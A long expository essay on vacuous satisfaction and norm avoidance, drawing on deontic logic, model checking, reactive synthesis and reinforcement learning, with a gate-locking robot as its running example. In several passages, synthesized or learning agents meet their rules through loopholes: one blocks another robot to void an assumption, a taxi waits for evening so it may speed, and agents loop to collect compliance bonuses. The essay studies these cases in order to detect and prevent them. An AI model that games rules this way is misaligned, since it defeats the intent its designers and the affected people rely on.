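A deadline that the agent can prevent is still safe if the agent would lose more by preventing it than by complying. Suppose the gate must be open for an hour before the robot's first trip. The robot could avoid this deadline by never setting out, but it would lose the 100 points it earns from its trips.

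The larger weakness is that a duty to have the gate open at some time before noon lets the robot choose an hour when nobody is about, such as four in the morning. To prevent that, the designer must require the gate to be open throughout the period when people want to cross. The robot breaks this duty as soon as it locks the gate during that period, so the duty no longer needs a deadline.

### Agents that disable themselves

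An agent may also try to escape a duty by making itself unable to fulfil it. Von Wright accepts that "ought" implies "can", but in *Norms and Existence* he takes "can" to mean general ability. Otherwise, anyone who tried to obey an order and failed would never have been bound by it. Being hindered on one occasion therefore does not cancel a rule, and the robot behind its locked gate is still subject to the rule about pedestrians. A robot without working brakes differs because it has lost the general ability.

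Von Wright gives the example of a soldier who refuses an order to swim across a river because he can't swim. If he really can't swim, his superiors cannot punish him for disobeying, but they can punish him for not having learned to swim if his training required it. Likewise, a robot that can't stop because its brakes have worn out can be blamed for letting them wear out.

Vranas (2018), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can Obey*, reaches a similar result for particular occasions. Suppose you have promised to attend a wedding in Boston at four, and you deliberately miss the only flight, which leaves at noon. Vranas holds that at noon you lose the obligation to attend, because you can no longer fulfil it. But just before noon you were obligated not to miss the flight, and you are to blame for missing it and for the bad consequences. You may also acquire new duties, such as looking for another way to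 get there. This could explain why people in the lunch experiment said that the man who left too late still ought to keep his promise. They may have been blaming him for the earlier choice.

For conditional obligations, Vranas proposes a weaker requirement, that "ought" implies "can obey". An agent can obey an obligation if it can make sure not to violate it. Suppose you must vaccinate someone tomorrow if you synthesize a vaccine today. Even if you can't synthesize one, you can obey, because you can make sure that you don't both synthesize it and fail to vaccinate. By this principle, a robot with failed brakes still has its conditional duty to wait for pedestrians as long as it can lock the gate. It then obeys by locking the gate, which is the right answer for that robot.

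Vranas adds that an agent has an obligation only while a violation is still possible. If you promise to stay in a room until noon and someone welds the only door shut at 11:55, your obligation ends then. A robot that locks the gate and keeps the key could still let people in and drive through them, so its obligation continues. If it throws away the key and nobody else can open the gate, its obligation ends.

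An agent can lose a duty by making a violation either certain or impossible, but the duty gives it a reason to avoid only the first. Missing the flight guarantees that you will break your promise, so the promise gives you a reason to catch the flight. Similarly, the rule about pedestrians gives the robot a reason to maintain its brakes while the gate is open, because worn brakes make a violation likely. But the rule gives the robot no reason to leave the gate open, since locking it makes a violation impossible. That reason has to come from the pedestrians' interest in crossing, which is not part of the rule.

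## How do engineers detect and prevent vacuous satisfaction?

To detect vacuous satisfaction, engineers change part of a rule and check whether the changed rule still holds. To prevent it, they require the system to keep certain events in its surroundings possible. This is one way to write the pedestrians' interest in crossing into the specification. Both methods distinguish a locked gate from an open gate that nobody happens to use, but neither catches the horn, because it makes pedestrians rare without making them impossible.

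### Requests that never come

Hardware designers often write requirements in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every moment from now on", F means "at some moment from now on" (not "forbidden", as in deontic logic), and X means "at the next moment". Two more symbols cover the different ways events could unfold: A means "on every possible path" and E means "on some possible path". The requirement that every request is eventually granted becomes

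AG(request → AF grant).

In words, on every path, every request is eventually followed by a grant. A program called a model checker takes such a requirement and a model of a design, and determines whether the requirement holds in every state the design can reach. If it doesn't, the model checker produces a counterexample, a run that breaks the requirement. If it does, most model checkers give no further explanation, as Kupferman and Vardi (2002) point out in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*.

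The requirement that every request be granted holds vacuously in a design that never receives one. An engineer who sees the requirement pass may conclude that the circuit for issuing grants works, although it has never been used. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) adds that when requests come from the environment (everything outside the system that sends it inputs), any system satisfies the requirement if the environment sends none.

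### Replacing part of a rule with "true" or "false"

Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa gave the standard definition. A requirement holds vacuously in a design if it holds and has some part that one could replace with anything without making it fail.

Nobody could try every replacement, but trying the most demanding one is enough. Purandare and Somenzi (2002), in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe the check:

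1. Choose a part of the formula and count the negations that apply to it. The condition of an "if" counts as negated, because "if p then q" is equivalent to "not-p or q".
2. If the number is even, replace the part with "false". If it is odd, replace it with "true". Either way, the result is the strictest version of the requirement that any replacement could produce.
3. Run the model checker on the strict version. If it holds, so does every other version, which means that the part makes no difference and the original requirement held vacuously.

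In the example, replacing "AF grant" with "false" gives AG(request → false), which is equivalent to AG ¬request and means there is never a request. Replacing "request" with "true" gives AG AF grant, which means grants keep occurring whether or not there are requests.

If the strict version "there is never a request" fails, its counterexample is a run that contains a request. Because the original requirement holds, a grant follows. Such a run is called an interesting witness, and it shows the engineer a case in which the design met the requirement by granting a request.

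The same check works on the crossing rule, AG(p → q), where p means "someone is on the crossing" and q means "the robot waits". Each trip counts as one moment in the table.

| What the robot does | Is it true that nobody is ever on the crossing (AG ¬p)? | Is it true that the robot waits on every trip (AG q)? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks the gate | Yes | No | Vacuous |
| Yields | No | No | Not vacuous |
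| Sounds the horn | No | No | Not vacuous |
| Lures people | No | Yes | Vacuous |

The check flags the lock because the trigger never occurs. It flags luring because the trigger always occurs, so the "if" has no effect. The witness for the honest robot is a run in which someone comes and the robot waits. The horn has a similar witness because one person in five still comes, so it passes. Luring would pass too if the music attracted people on only 99% of trips.

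A model checker examines every possible run, so it gives different results for a locked gate and an open gate that nobody used that day. The accounts of commands discussed earlier treat those two cases alike. But the check needs a model of the robot and its surroundings, so an inspector who has only a log cannot use it. The result also doesn't depend on who locked the gate, so it would be the same if the city had closed the crossing for repairs.

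### How often it happens, and when it matters

Beer and colleagues observed in 1997 that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first formal verification runs of a new hardware design. Gurfinkel and Chechik also quote them as saying that "vacuous passes always point to a real problem", which may be in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. The 20% figure comes from one laboratory's experience with hardware. It reflects people's mistakes rather than agents avoiding their duties, so it indicates how easily a rule can hold for the wrong reason by accident.

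A case study by Purandare and Somenzi gives an idea of the mistakes. They checked a circuit that multiplies numbers but does not handle certain very small ones. One requirement was that if the circuit starts with two inputs it can handle, its output is also a number it can handle. An earlier method that replaced only the conclusion of such requirements with "false" had reported no problems. When Purandare and Somenzi replaced each of the smallest parts of the formula in turn, 20 of the 24 strict versions held. The results led them to three discoveries:

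- The model of the environment never set the signal that starts the multiplier.
- An overflow could corrupt the leading digit of the exponent.
- The output was always of the right kind, whatever the inputs, so the requirement did not need its condition.

Purandare and Somenzi's more thorough check also produced false alarms. In a standard exercise about philosophers who share chopsticks, it gave a vacuity warning for a rule against two neighbours holding the same chopstick, only because a shorter formula expressed the same rule. Purandare and Somenzi thought the bugs they found justified such false alarms.

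Later experience favoured narrower checks. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015) note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers do not regard every vacuity found in real applications as a problem, and that some definitions of vacuity require slow algorithms. Engineers may therefore wait a long time for results of no interest. Ben-David and colleagues recommend looking only for "temporal antecedent failure", which roughly means that a rule's condition never occurs. In their experience, this always indicates a problem, and finding it adds almost nothing to the running time.

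This largely reconciles the two findings. Beer's group examined a narrow range of replacements, mostly ones that reveal a missing trigger, while later definitions also covered parts that are merely redundant. A missing trigger is the more reliable warning sign, and a locked gate produces it too. However, hardware engineers normally expect the trigger to occur, whereas in other settings its absence can mean successful prevention, as when a fire authority prevents every fire.

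Engineers can detect some vacuity before they have a system to check. In *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues call a specification inherently vacuous if every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. For example, "if busy, a grant eventually follows, and if not busy, a grant eventually follows" is equivalent to requiring that grants keep coming. For systems without outside inputs, detecting this takes an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the formula. For systems that respond to an environment, it may take doubly exponential time, but this is no worse than deciding whether any system can meet the specification. The crossing rule is not inherently vacuous, because a robot that waits only when someone comes satisfies it non-vacuously. The designer would therefore not learn about the lock by checking the rule in advance.

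### Programs that win by breaking their assumptions

In reactive synthesis, a computer constructs a program from its specification. The algorithm treats this as a game in which the environment chooses the inputs and the system chooses the outputs. The system wins if the resulting run satisfies the specification, and the algorithm searches for a strategy that wins against every environment. Few systems can achieve anything useful in every environment, so designers usually write the specification as "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold".

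Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare such a specification to the promise of a football coach who undertakes to win a match provided that none of the team's players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes. Their formal example has two assumptions and a guarantee:

- Requests keep coming forever: GF r.
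- After a request, no new request comes until there has been a grant: G(r → X(¬r W g)), where W means "unless and until".
- The system guarantees a grant at the moment after each request: G(r → X g).

A system that never grants anything satisfies this specification. After its first request, the environment must either wait forever for a grant, which violates the assumption that requests keep coming, or send another request, which violates the assumption that it waits for a grant first. Either way an assumption fails, so "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold" is true, and the system wins.

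Synthesis programs do produce such strategies. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes two robots in a maze with three columns and two rows, where only the middle column connects the rows. The first robot, which is the one being designed, must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. The designer assumes that the second robot keeps visiting the lower left and upper right corners, so it never blocks the passage for good. The synthesis tool slugs produced a strategy in which the first robot waits for the second to go up, moves into the lower left corner and stays there forever. The second robot can never return to that corner, so the assumption fails and the first robot no longer has to visit its own corners. The standard algorithm produced a blocking strategy in all five maze sizes tested.

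Unlike the parked robot, the robot at the crossing does not have to abandon its own task. Suppose the designer assumes that people keep coming to the crossing and requires the robot to wait for them. If the robot locks the gate, it breaks the assumption but still keeps its guarantee, because there is nobody to wait for. A remedy that only stops systems from neglecting their guarantees will therefore not stop the robot from locking the gate.

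### Assumptions that the system cannot break

One remedy is to allow only assumptions that the system cannot falsify. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) starts with a guarantee that no system can meet unaided and computes an assumption that makes it achievable. For example, a system may have to keep its output on until an input arrives, which it cannot ensure because the input may never arrive. Assuming that the input eventually arrives makes the specification satisfiable. It also becomes formally satisfiable if the assumption is that the output eventually comes on, but only because the system can falsify that assumption by keeping the output off, and so satisfy the specification vacuously.

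To exclude such assumptions, they require that some environment can satisfy the assumption whatever the system does. They check this by playing the game with the roles reversed. The assumptions in the request example fail because the system can make them false by withholding grants. "People keep coming to the crossing" also fails if the robot can lock people out.

The check thus reveals the robot's loophole but does not remove it. The designer might instead write the assumption that people keep coming as long as the gate is open. The robot can't falsify this assumption, because locking the gate makes it vacuously true. But the robot can still lock the gate, and it then meets its guarantee vacuously too. The check is also rather strict. It rejects the reasonable assumption about the other robot in the maze because that assumption's truth depends on the first robot's cooperation.

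Good assumptions can also be hard to find, and there may be no single weakest assumption that is sufficient. Chatterjee and colleagues split assumptions into moves that the environment must never make and moves that it must keep making if it has the chance. They can efficiently compute a minimal set of forbidden moves. Finding the smallest set of moves that must recur is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. For simpler kinds of guarantee, however, an algorithm can quickly find a set in which every move is needed.

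### Guarantees that outlast the assumptions

Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport proposed requiring a system to keep its guarantees at least as long as its environment keeps the assumptions. A system that breaks a guarantee first then violates the requirement, even if it later forces the environment to break an assumption.

Bloem and colleagues describe a version of this requirement for GR(1), a restricted type of specification for which synthesis is comparatively fast. Each GR(1) assumption or guarantee describes something that must hold at every step or something that must happen again and again. In the strict version, the system must keep its step-by-step guarantees for as long as the environment keeps its step-by-step assumptions. The system that grants nothing now loses, because it breaks its guarantee one step after the first request, before the environment has broken any step-by-step assumption.

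But if the guarantee is only that every request is granted eventually, the system can again keep delaying without having definitely broken the guarantee at any point, just as the clerk who never closes the file never misses the refund deadline. The requirement doesn't help at the crossing either, because a robot behind a locked gate keeps its guarantee at every step.

### Giving the environment a goal of its own

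The remedies so far treat the environment as an opponent. Assume-guarantee synthesis instead treats it as a second system with its own specification. As Bloem and colleagues explain it, an algorithm designs two programs that together satisfy both specifications. Each program must also meet its own specification when paired with any other version of its partner that meets the partner's specification.

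Suppose one program must keep sending signals, never twice in a row, and another must repeat each signal one step later. If the first program sends a signal every third step, the second could follow a fixed timetable without detecting the signals. That would fail if someone replaced the first program with one that signals every second step, so the second program must detect the signals to work with both.

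At the crossing, the designer could give pedestrians their own specification, which requires that they keep getting across. Locking the gate would then fail, because both specifications must hold. This makes the pedestrians' interest in crossing an explicit part of the problem, whereas the original rule protected only their safety.

Giving the pedestrians a goal and assuming that everyone acts rationally is not enough to rule out vacuous satisfaction. Some synthesis methods require only a Nash equilibrium, in which no party can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Bloem and colleagues note that such a solution may satisfy one program's specification but not the other's, provided that the other has no better strategy. A locked gate is an equilibrium of this kind because the robot meets its specification and the pedestrians cannot get across whatever they do.

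### Always leaving the other player a chance

Another approach builds the vacuity check into synthesis. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) recommends constructing a program that satisfies the specification but none of its stricter versions. This would exclude a robot that locks the gate before the first trip, but not one that locks it after the first pedestrian, because a single witness is enough to pass.

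Obliging games close this gap by requiring the chance to persist. The system must achieve a strong condition whatever the other player does. The other player has a weak condition, and however the game has gone so far, some continuation consistent with the system's strategy must satisfy it. Hausmann and Piterman (2024), in *Faster and Smaller Solutions of Obliging Games*, call a strategy that meets both requirements graciously winning. In the request example, the weak condition could be that requests keep coming. At the crossing, the strong condition is that the robot never drives through anyone, and the weak condition is that people keep crossing. Once the robot has locked the gate for good, no continuation satisfies the weak condition, so its strategy is not graciously winning.

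Control engineers have long imposed a similar requirement, that a supervisor be non-conflicting. A supervisor controls a machine by switching off some of the events that could happen next, but it cannot switch off others. It is non-conflicting if every finite sequence of events it allows can continue in a way that fulfils the assumptions about the machine. Majumdar and Schmuck (2020), in *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game*, observe that without this requirement a controller can "cheat" by preventing the machine from satisfying the assumptions. An algorithm for constructing such supervisors for machines that run forever had existed since 1995, but it was so intricate that, to their knowledge, nobody had implemented it. They showed how to translate the problem into an obliging game, which standard synthesis methods can solve.

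Majumdar and colleagues added the same requirement to GR(1) synthesis. In temporal logic, it has the form AG EF a, where a stands for a state that the assumptions require the environment to keep reaching. This means that from every state the system can reach, some path leads to a. In the maze, their algorithm produces a strategy in which the robot lets the other one pass, takes its own turn in the passage, and repeats this forever.

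No single run shows whether a system meets this requirement. An uneventful day at the crossing could come from a robot that left the gate open or from one that locked it, and the two differ only in the runs that could have happened but didn't. Majumdar and colleagues point out that the requirement therefore can't be replaced with another clause in an ordinary specification, which judges each run separately. Engineers have to change the algorithm itself.

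### What the remedy costs

In theory, the number of operations on sets of states grows with the square of the number of states for both the environmentally friendly algorithm and the standard one. In the experiments, the environmentally friendly algorithm was about ten times slower than the standard one and produced much larger strategies.

| Size of maze | Standard algorithm | Environmentally friendly algorithm |
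|---|---|---|
| 3 columns, 2 rows | 10 states, under 1 second | 46 states, under 1 second |
| 3 columns, 20 rows | 64 states, 21 seconds | 5,799 states, 201 seconds |
| 63 columns, 2 rows | 397 states, under 1 second | 14,259 states, 32 seconds |

The comparison is unfair to the new algorithm because every strategy in the middle column wins by blocking the other robot. Majumdar and colleagues repeated the test with the other robot able to move faster and jump over the first, which made blocking impossible. In the maze with 20 rows, the standard algorithm then needed 3,926 states and the new one 6,000. Most of the extra size in the first test therefore came from doing the task instead of avoiding it.

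Obliging games allow more general conditions and used to take much more computation to solve. Earlier methods translated the weak condition into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the game as it is played, and this could make the problem exponentially larger. Hausmann and Piterman avoid the translation. At each stage, the system commits to a complete future course of play that satisfies both conditions. The other player can accept this course or leave it at any of its own turns, and if it leaves, the system must offer a new course from that point.

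As a result, the memory a strategy needs grows only in proportion to the size of the weak condition. For one common combination of conditions, the bound falls from 2^(k+1) × d × k memory values to (4d + 2k) × n, where d and k measure the size of the strong and weak conditions and n is the number of positions in the game. With d = 5, k = 20 and n = 1,000, it falls from about 210 million to 60,000. For some simpler weak conditions, the old bound is slightly lower.

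The gain in running time varies. Suppose the strong condition is that each of d kinds of request keeps being granted if it keeps coming, and the weak condition is that all d kinds keep coming. The bound on the running time then falls by a factor of d⁴, which is 10,000 for ten kinds of request. But the bound still contains (d!)⁶, where d! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to d, so large specifications remain impractical in the worst case.

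### Possible but rare

For the crossing, this approach gives the rule "pedestrians must always remain able to cross". A robot that locks the gate for the whole day breaks the rule as soon as it turns the key. Like the ban on hindering pedestrians, the rule permits a footbridge. It also permits luring people, but the robot would gain too little from that to do it.

The rule also allows the horn. A pedestrian still appears with probability 0.1 on each trip, so it is always possible for someone to cross. Sounding the horn has a payoff of 97 and yielding has 95, so the robot sounds the horn and four out of five people stay away. The result would be the same if only one person in a million ignored the horn, because EF requires only that some path exists, however unlikely.

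The rule's wording about time leaves another gap. If the robot could unlock the gate without penalty, it could keep it locked for nine trips and open it for the tenth. Until the last trip, it would still be possible for someone to cross later that day. The robot would lose 2 for locking the gate and an expected 0.5 by waiting, for a payoff of 97.5, which is higher than even the payoff from using the horn. The designer can prevent this by requiring that someone be able to cross on every trip, but using the horn also meets that requirement.

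Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their method, which assumes a "maximally flexible" environment. At one point in the maze, their robot leaves the other one a path to the upper right corner but blocks its way back to the lower left. If the other robot had to go back to recharge first, it could never use the open path. Similarly, a gate that opens for ten seconds per trip can be crossed only by people who can run.

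Finally, the rule conflicts with safety if the robot is already rolling towards the crossing with failed brakes. A synthesis program would then report that no strategy meets the specification. Majumdar and colleagues suggest looking for a strategy that violates the specification as little as possible, but leave this to future work. The designer would have to decide that hitting someone is the worse violation.

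### What a probabilistic rule would need

To cover the horn, the rule must concern how likely people are to cross, which requires a model with probabilities. Bloem and colleagues discuss models in which the environment behaves randomly instead of acting as an opponent, but warn that the best strategy against a random environment may fail against a hostile one. It would be unwise to let the robot drive through the crossing because a pedestrian is unlikely, so the designer should keep the rule against hitting people absolute and use probabilities only for people's opportunity to cross. Piterman and Chatterjee (2015) study games of this kind in *Obligation Blackwell Games and p-Automata*. They add a condition called obligations to two-player games and use it to define when an automaton accepts a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities.

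The rule also needs a minimum probability that someone comes on each trip. Setting it at 0.45 would exclude both the horn and the lock and make yielding the best remaining option. The minimum must apply to every trip rather than to the day's average, because a robot that shut the gate for one trip in ten would still average exactly 0.45.

A fixed minimum would force the robot to lure people in bad weather, like the required chance of a safe crossing discussed earlier. The designer could instead require at least 90% of the probability there would have been if the robot had never interfered. That is 0.45 on an ordinary day, when the probability would have been 0.5, and 0.27 when bad weather lowers it to 0.3. If the comparison were instead with what would happen if the robot stopped interfering now, people it frightened away for good last week would no longer count. An upper limit, say 110%,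 would also rule out luring if another part of the specification rewards it.

Even then, the overall probability can stay the same while the mix of people changes. For example, a robot could frighten off people who walk slowly and attract the same number who walk fast. If the designer cares about this, the minimum must apply to each group separately.

An inspector can use a log to detect changes in how often a situation occurs, but not changes in whether it was possible. Suppose the inspector knows that the normal probability is 0.5 and investigates any day on which the log shows two pedestrians or fewer. The inspector would investigate on 93% of days if the robot sounds the horn and on 5.5% of days if it is honest. Small effects are much harder to detect. To distinguish a probability of 0.40 from the permitted 0.45, with a 5% risk of error either way, the inspector would need more than 1,000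 trips, or over 100 days of records. The weather and the season would also have to stay the same throughout, or the inspector would need to know how each affects the number of people who want to cross.

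## Why do larger penalties not help?

A larger penalty for violations deters the robot from driving through pedestrians, but it never makes yielding better than locking the gate, because neither involves a violation. In reinforcement learning, a designer can implement a prohibition by subtracting a penalty for each violation, by capping the expected number of violations, or by giving the avoidance of violations strict priority over reward. With any of these methods, the robot at the crossing still locks the gate.

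### Penalties, caps and priorities

Let P be the penalty for each violation. Driving through breaks the rule five times on average, so it earns 100 − 5P. Locking the gate earns 98 whatever P is, so the robot drives through if P is below 0.4 and locks the gate if P is higher. Yielding earns more than driving through once P exceeds 1, but it always earns 3 less than locking the gate.

This assumes that a robot trying to yield always succeeds. If it overlooks one pedestrian in 1,000, larger penalties make the lock look even better.

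| Penalty per violation | Drives through | Locks the gate | Sounds the horn | Yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99 | 98 | 97 | 95 |
| 1 | 95 | 98 | 97 | 95 |
| 1,000 | −4,900 | 98 | 96 | 90 |
| 10,000 | −49,900 | 98 | 87 | 45 |

A designer who responded to an accident by raising the penalty would therefore give the robot a stronger reason to shut people out.

A cap limits the robot's expected violations while it maximises its payoff. A cap of zero rules out driving through, so the robot locks the gate, which is its best remaining option. A looser cap does not help either. Suppose the cap is an average of one violation a day, and the robot may choose its policy at random each morning. Its best plan is to lock the gate on four days out of five, on average, and drive through everyone on the remaining days, for an average payoff of 98.4 a day. Leaving the gate open and yielding to four pedestrians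 out of five would meet the same cap but earn only 96.

Under strict priority, also called lexicographic selection, the agent keeps only the options that minimise expected violations, then picks the one with the highest reward. Alcaraz illustrates this with a self-driving taxi that can stop on the road for a customer or drive on to a parking spot at 30, 50 or 70 km/h. Stopping is worth 100 points and driving at 70 km/h is worth 80, but both break a norm, so the taxi discards them. It then chooses 50 km/h, worth 60 points, over 30 km/h, worth 40.

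At the crossing, the first step discards only driving through, and the second selects locking the gate. If the robot sometimes overlooks people, strict priority is worse than a penalty. Locking then has fewer expected violations than yielding, so the robot would lock the gate even if doing so subtracted 90 points instead of 2. Alcaraz also describes a relaxed version, in which the first step keeps every option within a chosen margin of the best. That keeps yielding, but it also keeps locking, which has the higher payoff.

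These methods all fail because they compare options only by violations and reward. Locking causes no more violations than yielding and earns more reward, so any method that ranks options by fewer violations and more reward will rank locking higher.

### A taxi that waits for the evening

Learning agents also exploit exceptions, a problem that Alcaraz and colleagues named norm avoidance. Alcaraz noticed it in a simulated taxi on a small grid. The taxi was allowed to speed only in the evening with a passenger aboard, when it counted as late. It lost one point per move, and driving fast halved that loss. In one version of the task, it lost nothing by waiting before it picked anyone up. After two million training steps, the taxi had learned to wait until evening so that it could speed. It earned the maximum of 140.5 points without violating any norm, even though the norms had strict priority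 over its reward.

The example of Pac-Man seeking out orange ghosts, which it may eat only in self-protection, has the same structure. Alcaraz attributes it to *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022). None of the eight sets of norms tested there includes the self-protection exception, so the example is probably best read as a thought experiment.

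Two of those tests did let Pac-Man gain from a first violation. Pac-Man collects food in a maze where two ghosts wander at random. Eating a "power pellet" makes the ghosts edible for a while, and each is then worth 200 points. A supervising program blocked any move that might eat a ghost, unless every available move might do so. In one version, a first violation allowed Pac-Man to eat ghosts for the rest of the game. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man committed 55 violations and ate 97 ghosts, compared with about 43 ghosts under an unconditional ban.

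Neufeld and colleagues think Pac-Man learned from the extra points to get into more situations where it could not avoid eating a ghost. It would then be escaping a duty by making itself unable to fulfil it. But the evidence is weak, because if each of the 43 ghosts was a violation, a rise to 55 could easily be chance.

### When is using an exception norm avoidance?

Alcaraz's definition distinguishes violation from non-compliance. An agent fails to comply with a norm when it does what the norm would forbid without an exception. It violates the norm only if no exception suspends, or "defeats", the norm at the time. The evening taxi therefore fails to comply with the speed limit without violating it.

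Non-compliance with a defeated norm counts as norm avoidance unless the agent has an excuse. The definition recognises two:

- Something other than the agent defeated the norm, and the agent had no compliant way to reach its goal.
- The agent defeated the norm on a fully compliant path to one of its goals, and every compliant path to that goal would have defeated it.

As worded, the definition requires both conditions. Some of the behaviour that Alcaraz marks as correct would then count as wrong, so either condition must be enough. A Pac-Man cornered by an orange ghost meets the first condition, while one that walks up to the ghost for the points meets neither.

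To apply the definition, a learning agent needs a test of whether it was responsible for defeating the norm. Let Q_D(s, a, n) be its estimate of what will happen to norm n if it takes action a in state s. The value is 0 if n will stay in force and −1 if n is certain to be defeated at some point. The agent is responsible if some other available action x satisfies

Q_D(s, x, n) > Q_D(s, a, n).

The agent could have made the defeat less likely, and it remembers this for the rest of the run. The estimate ignores how long the norm stays defeated, because otherwise an agent that took a long route after an unavoidable defeat would appear responsible for the defeat.

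This is a broad notion of responsibility. A Pac-Man that fails to run from an approaching orange ghost is as responsible as one that chases it, if running would have helped. Alcaraz suggests that other definitions may suit legal purposes better.

### Three methods and six cases

Alcaraz proposes three learning methods, all of which use strict priority but add further objectives between violations and reward.

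| Method | Order of priorities |
|---|---|
| Lex | Fewest violations; least non-compliance with norms the agent itself defeated; highest reward |
| Lex-C | Fewest violations; least non-compliance with norms the agent itself defeated; most goals reached; least non-compliance of any kind; highest reward |
| Lex-O | As Lex-C, but forgiving non-compliance if the agent defeated the norm while taking the best compliant path to another goal |

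Alcaraz tested the methods on six tiny environments in which every action has only one possible outcome. "Reward only" is the policy that maximises reward and ignores the norms. The last four columns show whether each method behaved correctly.

| Case | Correct behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A car may use the pavement if the road is blocked, and there is no other route | Use the pavement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
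| 2. The same, but there is a longer detour | Take the detour | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3. An agent may buy energy from the national grid only if it took less than the optimal amount from a shared pool | Take the optimal amount and buy nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. The same, but taking less also leaves energy for the neighbours | Leave energy for the neighbours, then buy | No | No | No | Yes |
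| 5. A tram may speed only if it is late, and it could leave on time | Leave on time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. The same, but waiting at a busy stop serves more passengers | Wait, then shorten the next stop instead of speeding | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The totals are one correct case for the reward-only policy, four for Lex, five for Lex-C and six for Lex-O, as Alcaraz reports.

Lex fails the second case because the car did not put the obstacle there, so driving on the pavement doesn't count against it, even though the car could have taken the detour. Lex-C corrects this by also minimising non-compliance that the agent is not responsible for.

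Lex-O's perfect score depends on a moral judgement about the fourth case, in which Lex and Lex-C leave energy for the neighbours and then don't buy any. Alcaraz thinks the agent is permitted to buy energy because it had a good reason for taking less, but suggests that anyone who disagrees should use Lex-C, which would then be right in all six cases.

The reward-only policy is also a weak baseline. It breaks the norm in the third, fourth and sixth cases, where an ordinary strict-priority agent would not. A strict-priority agent would have been a more informative comparison, because that kind of agent produced the evening taxi.

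These results show that the methods can work when someone has already described the situation in the right terms. For Lex-C and Lex-O, the designer must label the states in which the agent reaches a goal, and give separate labels to a goal that it can reach several times. In the test environments, a defeated norm also stays defeated. Where outcomes are uncertain, the correct path may be different, because an agent with strict priorities will minimise even a small chance of non-compliance. Alcaraz acknowledges that the methods also do not cover collaboration, in which two agents each create the exception the other needs.

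### Would these methods catch the lock?

An agent that uses an exception to defeat a norm still does what the norm was meant to prevent, but removing the trigger leaves no such act to detect. A robot that locks its gate has no violations and no non-compliance, so on both of Lex's first two priorities it ties with a robot that yields. The robot then chooses the option with the higher reward, which is locking the gate.

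Lex-C and Lex-O give the same result if the only goals are deliveries, since the robot completes those either way. If the designer adds the goal that someone gets across safely during the day, the lock fails that goal, but the robot then chooses luring. Luring achieves the goal with certainty and yielding with probability 0.999, and strict priority makes even that small difference decisive. Alcaraz's relaxed selection could correct this. A margin of 0.01 on the goal would rule out the horn and the lock but allow both yielding and luring, and the robot would choose yielding for its higher reward. However, it could still lock the gate after the first crossing.

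One might instead rewrite the trigger as an exception. "If someone is on the crossing, wait" is equivalent to "do not drive over the crossing, except when it is empty". In the second form, the robot creates an exception by locking the gate and then does what the norm would otherwise forbid, so Alcaraz's definition appears to cover it. The definition does not cover the honest robot, which has no other route and waits for the pedestrian to leave.

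However, the test of responsibility still does not detect the locking of the gate. It checks whether another action would have made it less likely that the norm would ever be defeated. The crossing is empty at some point whatever the robot does, so locking the gate does not change the result.

A designer could adapt the test to triggers by holding the robot responsible for an empty crossing if another action would have made a pedestrian more likely. The robot would then be responsible when it used the lock or the horn. But the honest robot would also be responsible, because it could have played music to attract pedestrians. To distinguish these cases, the test would need a baseline, such as how many people would have come if the robot had done nothing.

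### Restraining bolts

A restraining bolt is an add-on that gives a learning agent extra rewards for satisfying formulas in temporal logic. The name comes from the devices that enforce obedience in *Star Wars* droids. A small automaton tracks each formula as the agent acts, and the agent learns from both its surroundings and the automaton's state. The reward can therefore depend on earlier events, such as whether the agent has visited a market since leaving home.

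The original version rewards compliance, which causes problems when a rule is conditional. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, note that "whenever p, q" holds at every step until p occurs. An agent given a bonus for each step on which the formula holds therefore earns it before the rule requires anything, and can earn more by prolonging the task. In their experiments, agents got stuck in cycles.

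Their worked example is a merchant who collects wood and ore to sell at a market but must not take wood from trees. On the way, the merchant passes through a dangerous area with bandits. Let r be the bonus for each compliant step, and suppose each later step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. There are two requirements on r:

1. To make the merchant leave the wood alone and forgo the income from it, r must be more than 103.1.
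2. To make the merchant finish the journey instead of staying among the bandits to collect bonuses, r must be less than 60.0.

No bonus meets both conditions. The trees are not near the bandits, so the merchant collects the bonus there only because the rule is vacuously satisfied.

Neufeld and colleagues therefore reverse the scheme with a normative restraining bolt, which describes the violation, "at some point, p and not q", and subtracts a penalty when it occurs. The automaton then resets, so the agent can incur the penalty again for a later violation but not for one that has ended. The design follows Anderson's definition of obligation in terms of a sanction.

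This approach handles several kinds of rule that are difficult for ordinary temporal logic. In one test, the merchant had to stay out of dangerous areas and, if attacked in one, surrender its goods. The penalties were 5 for entering and 120 for refusing to surrender. When the only route led through a dangerous area, the merchant went in and gave up its goods. It then avoided a second dangerous area, even though it could have collected more by going through. Staying out meant the duty to surrender never arose, which is the right result here because the main rule is to stay out. In another test, a penalty of 50 for reaching the market after sunset made the merchant take a shorter and less profitable route.

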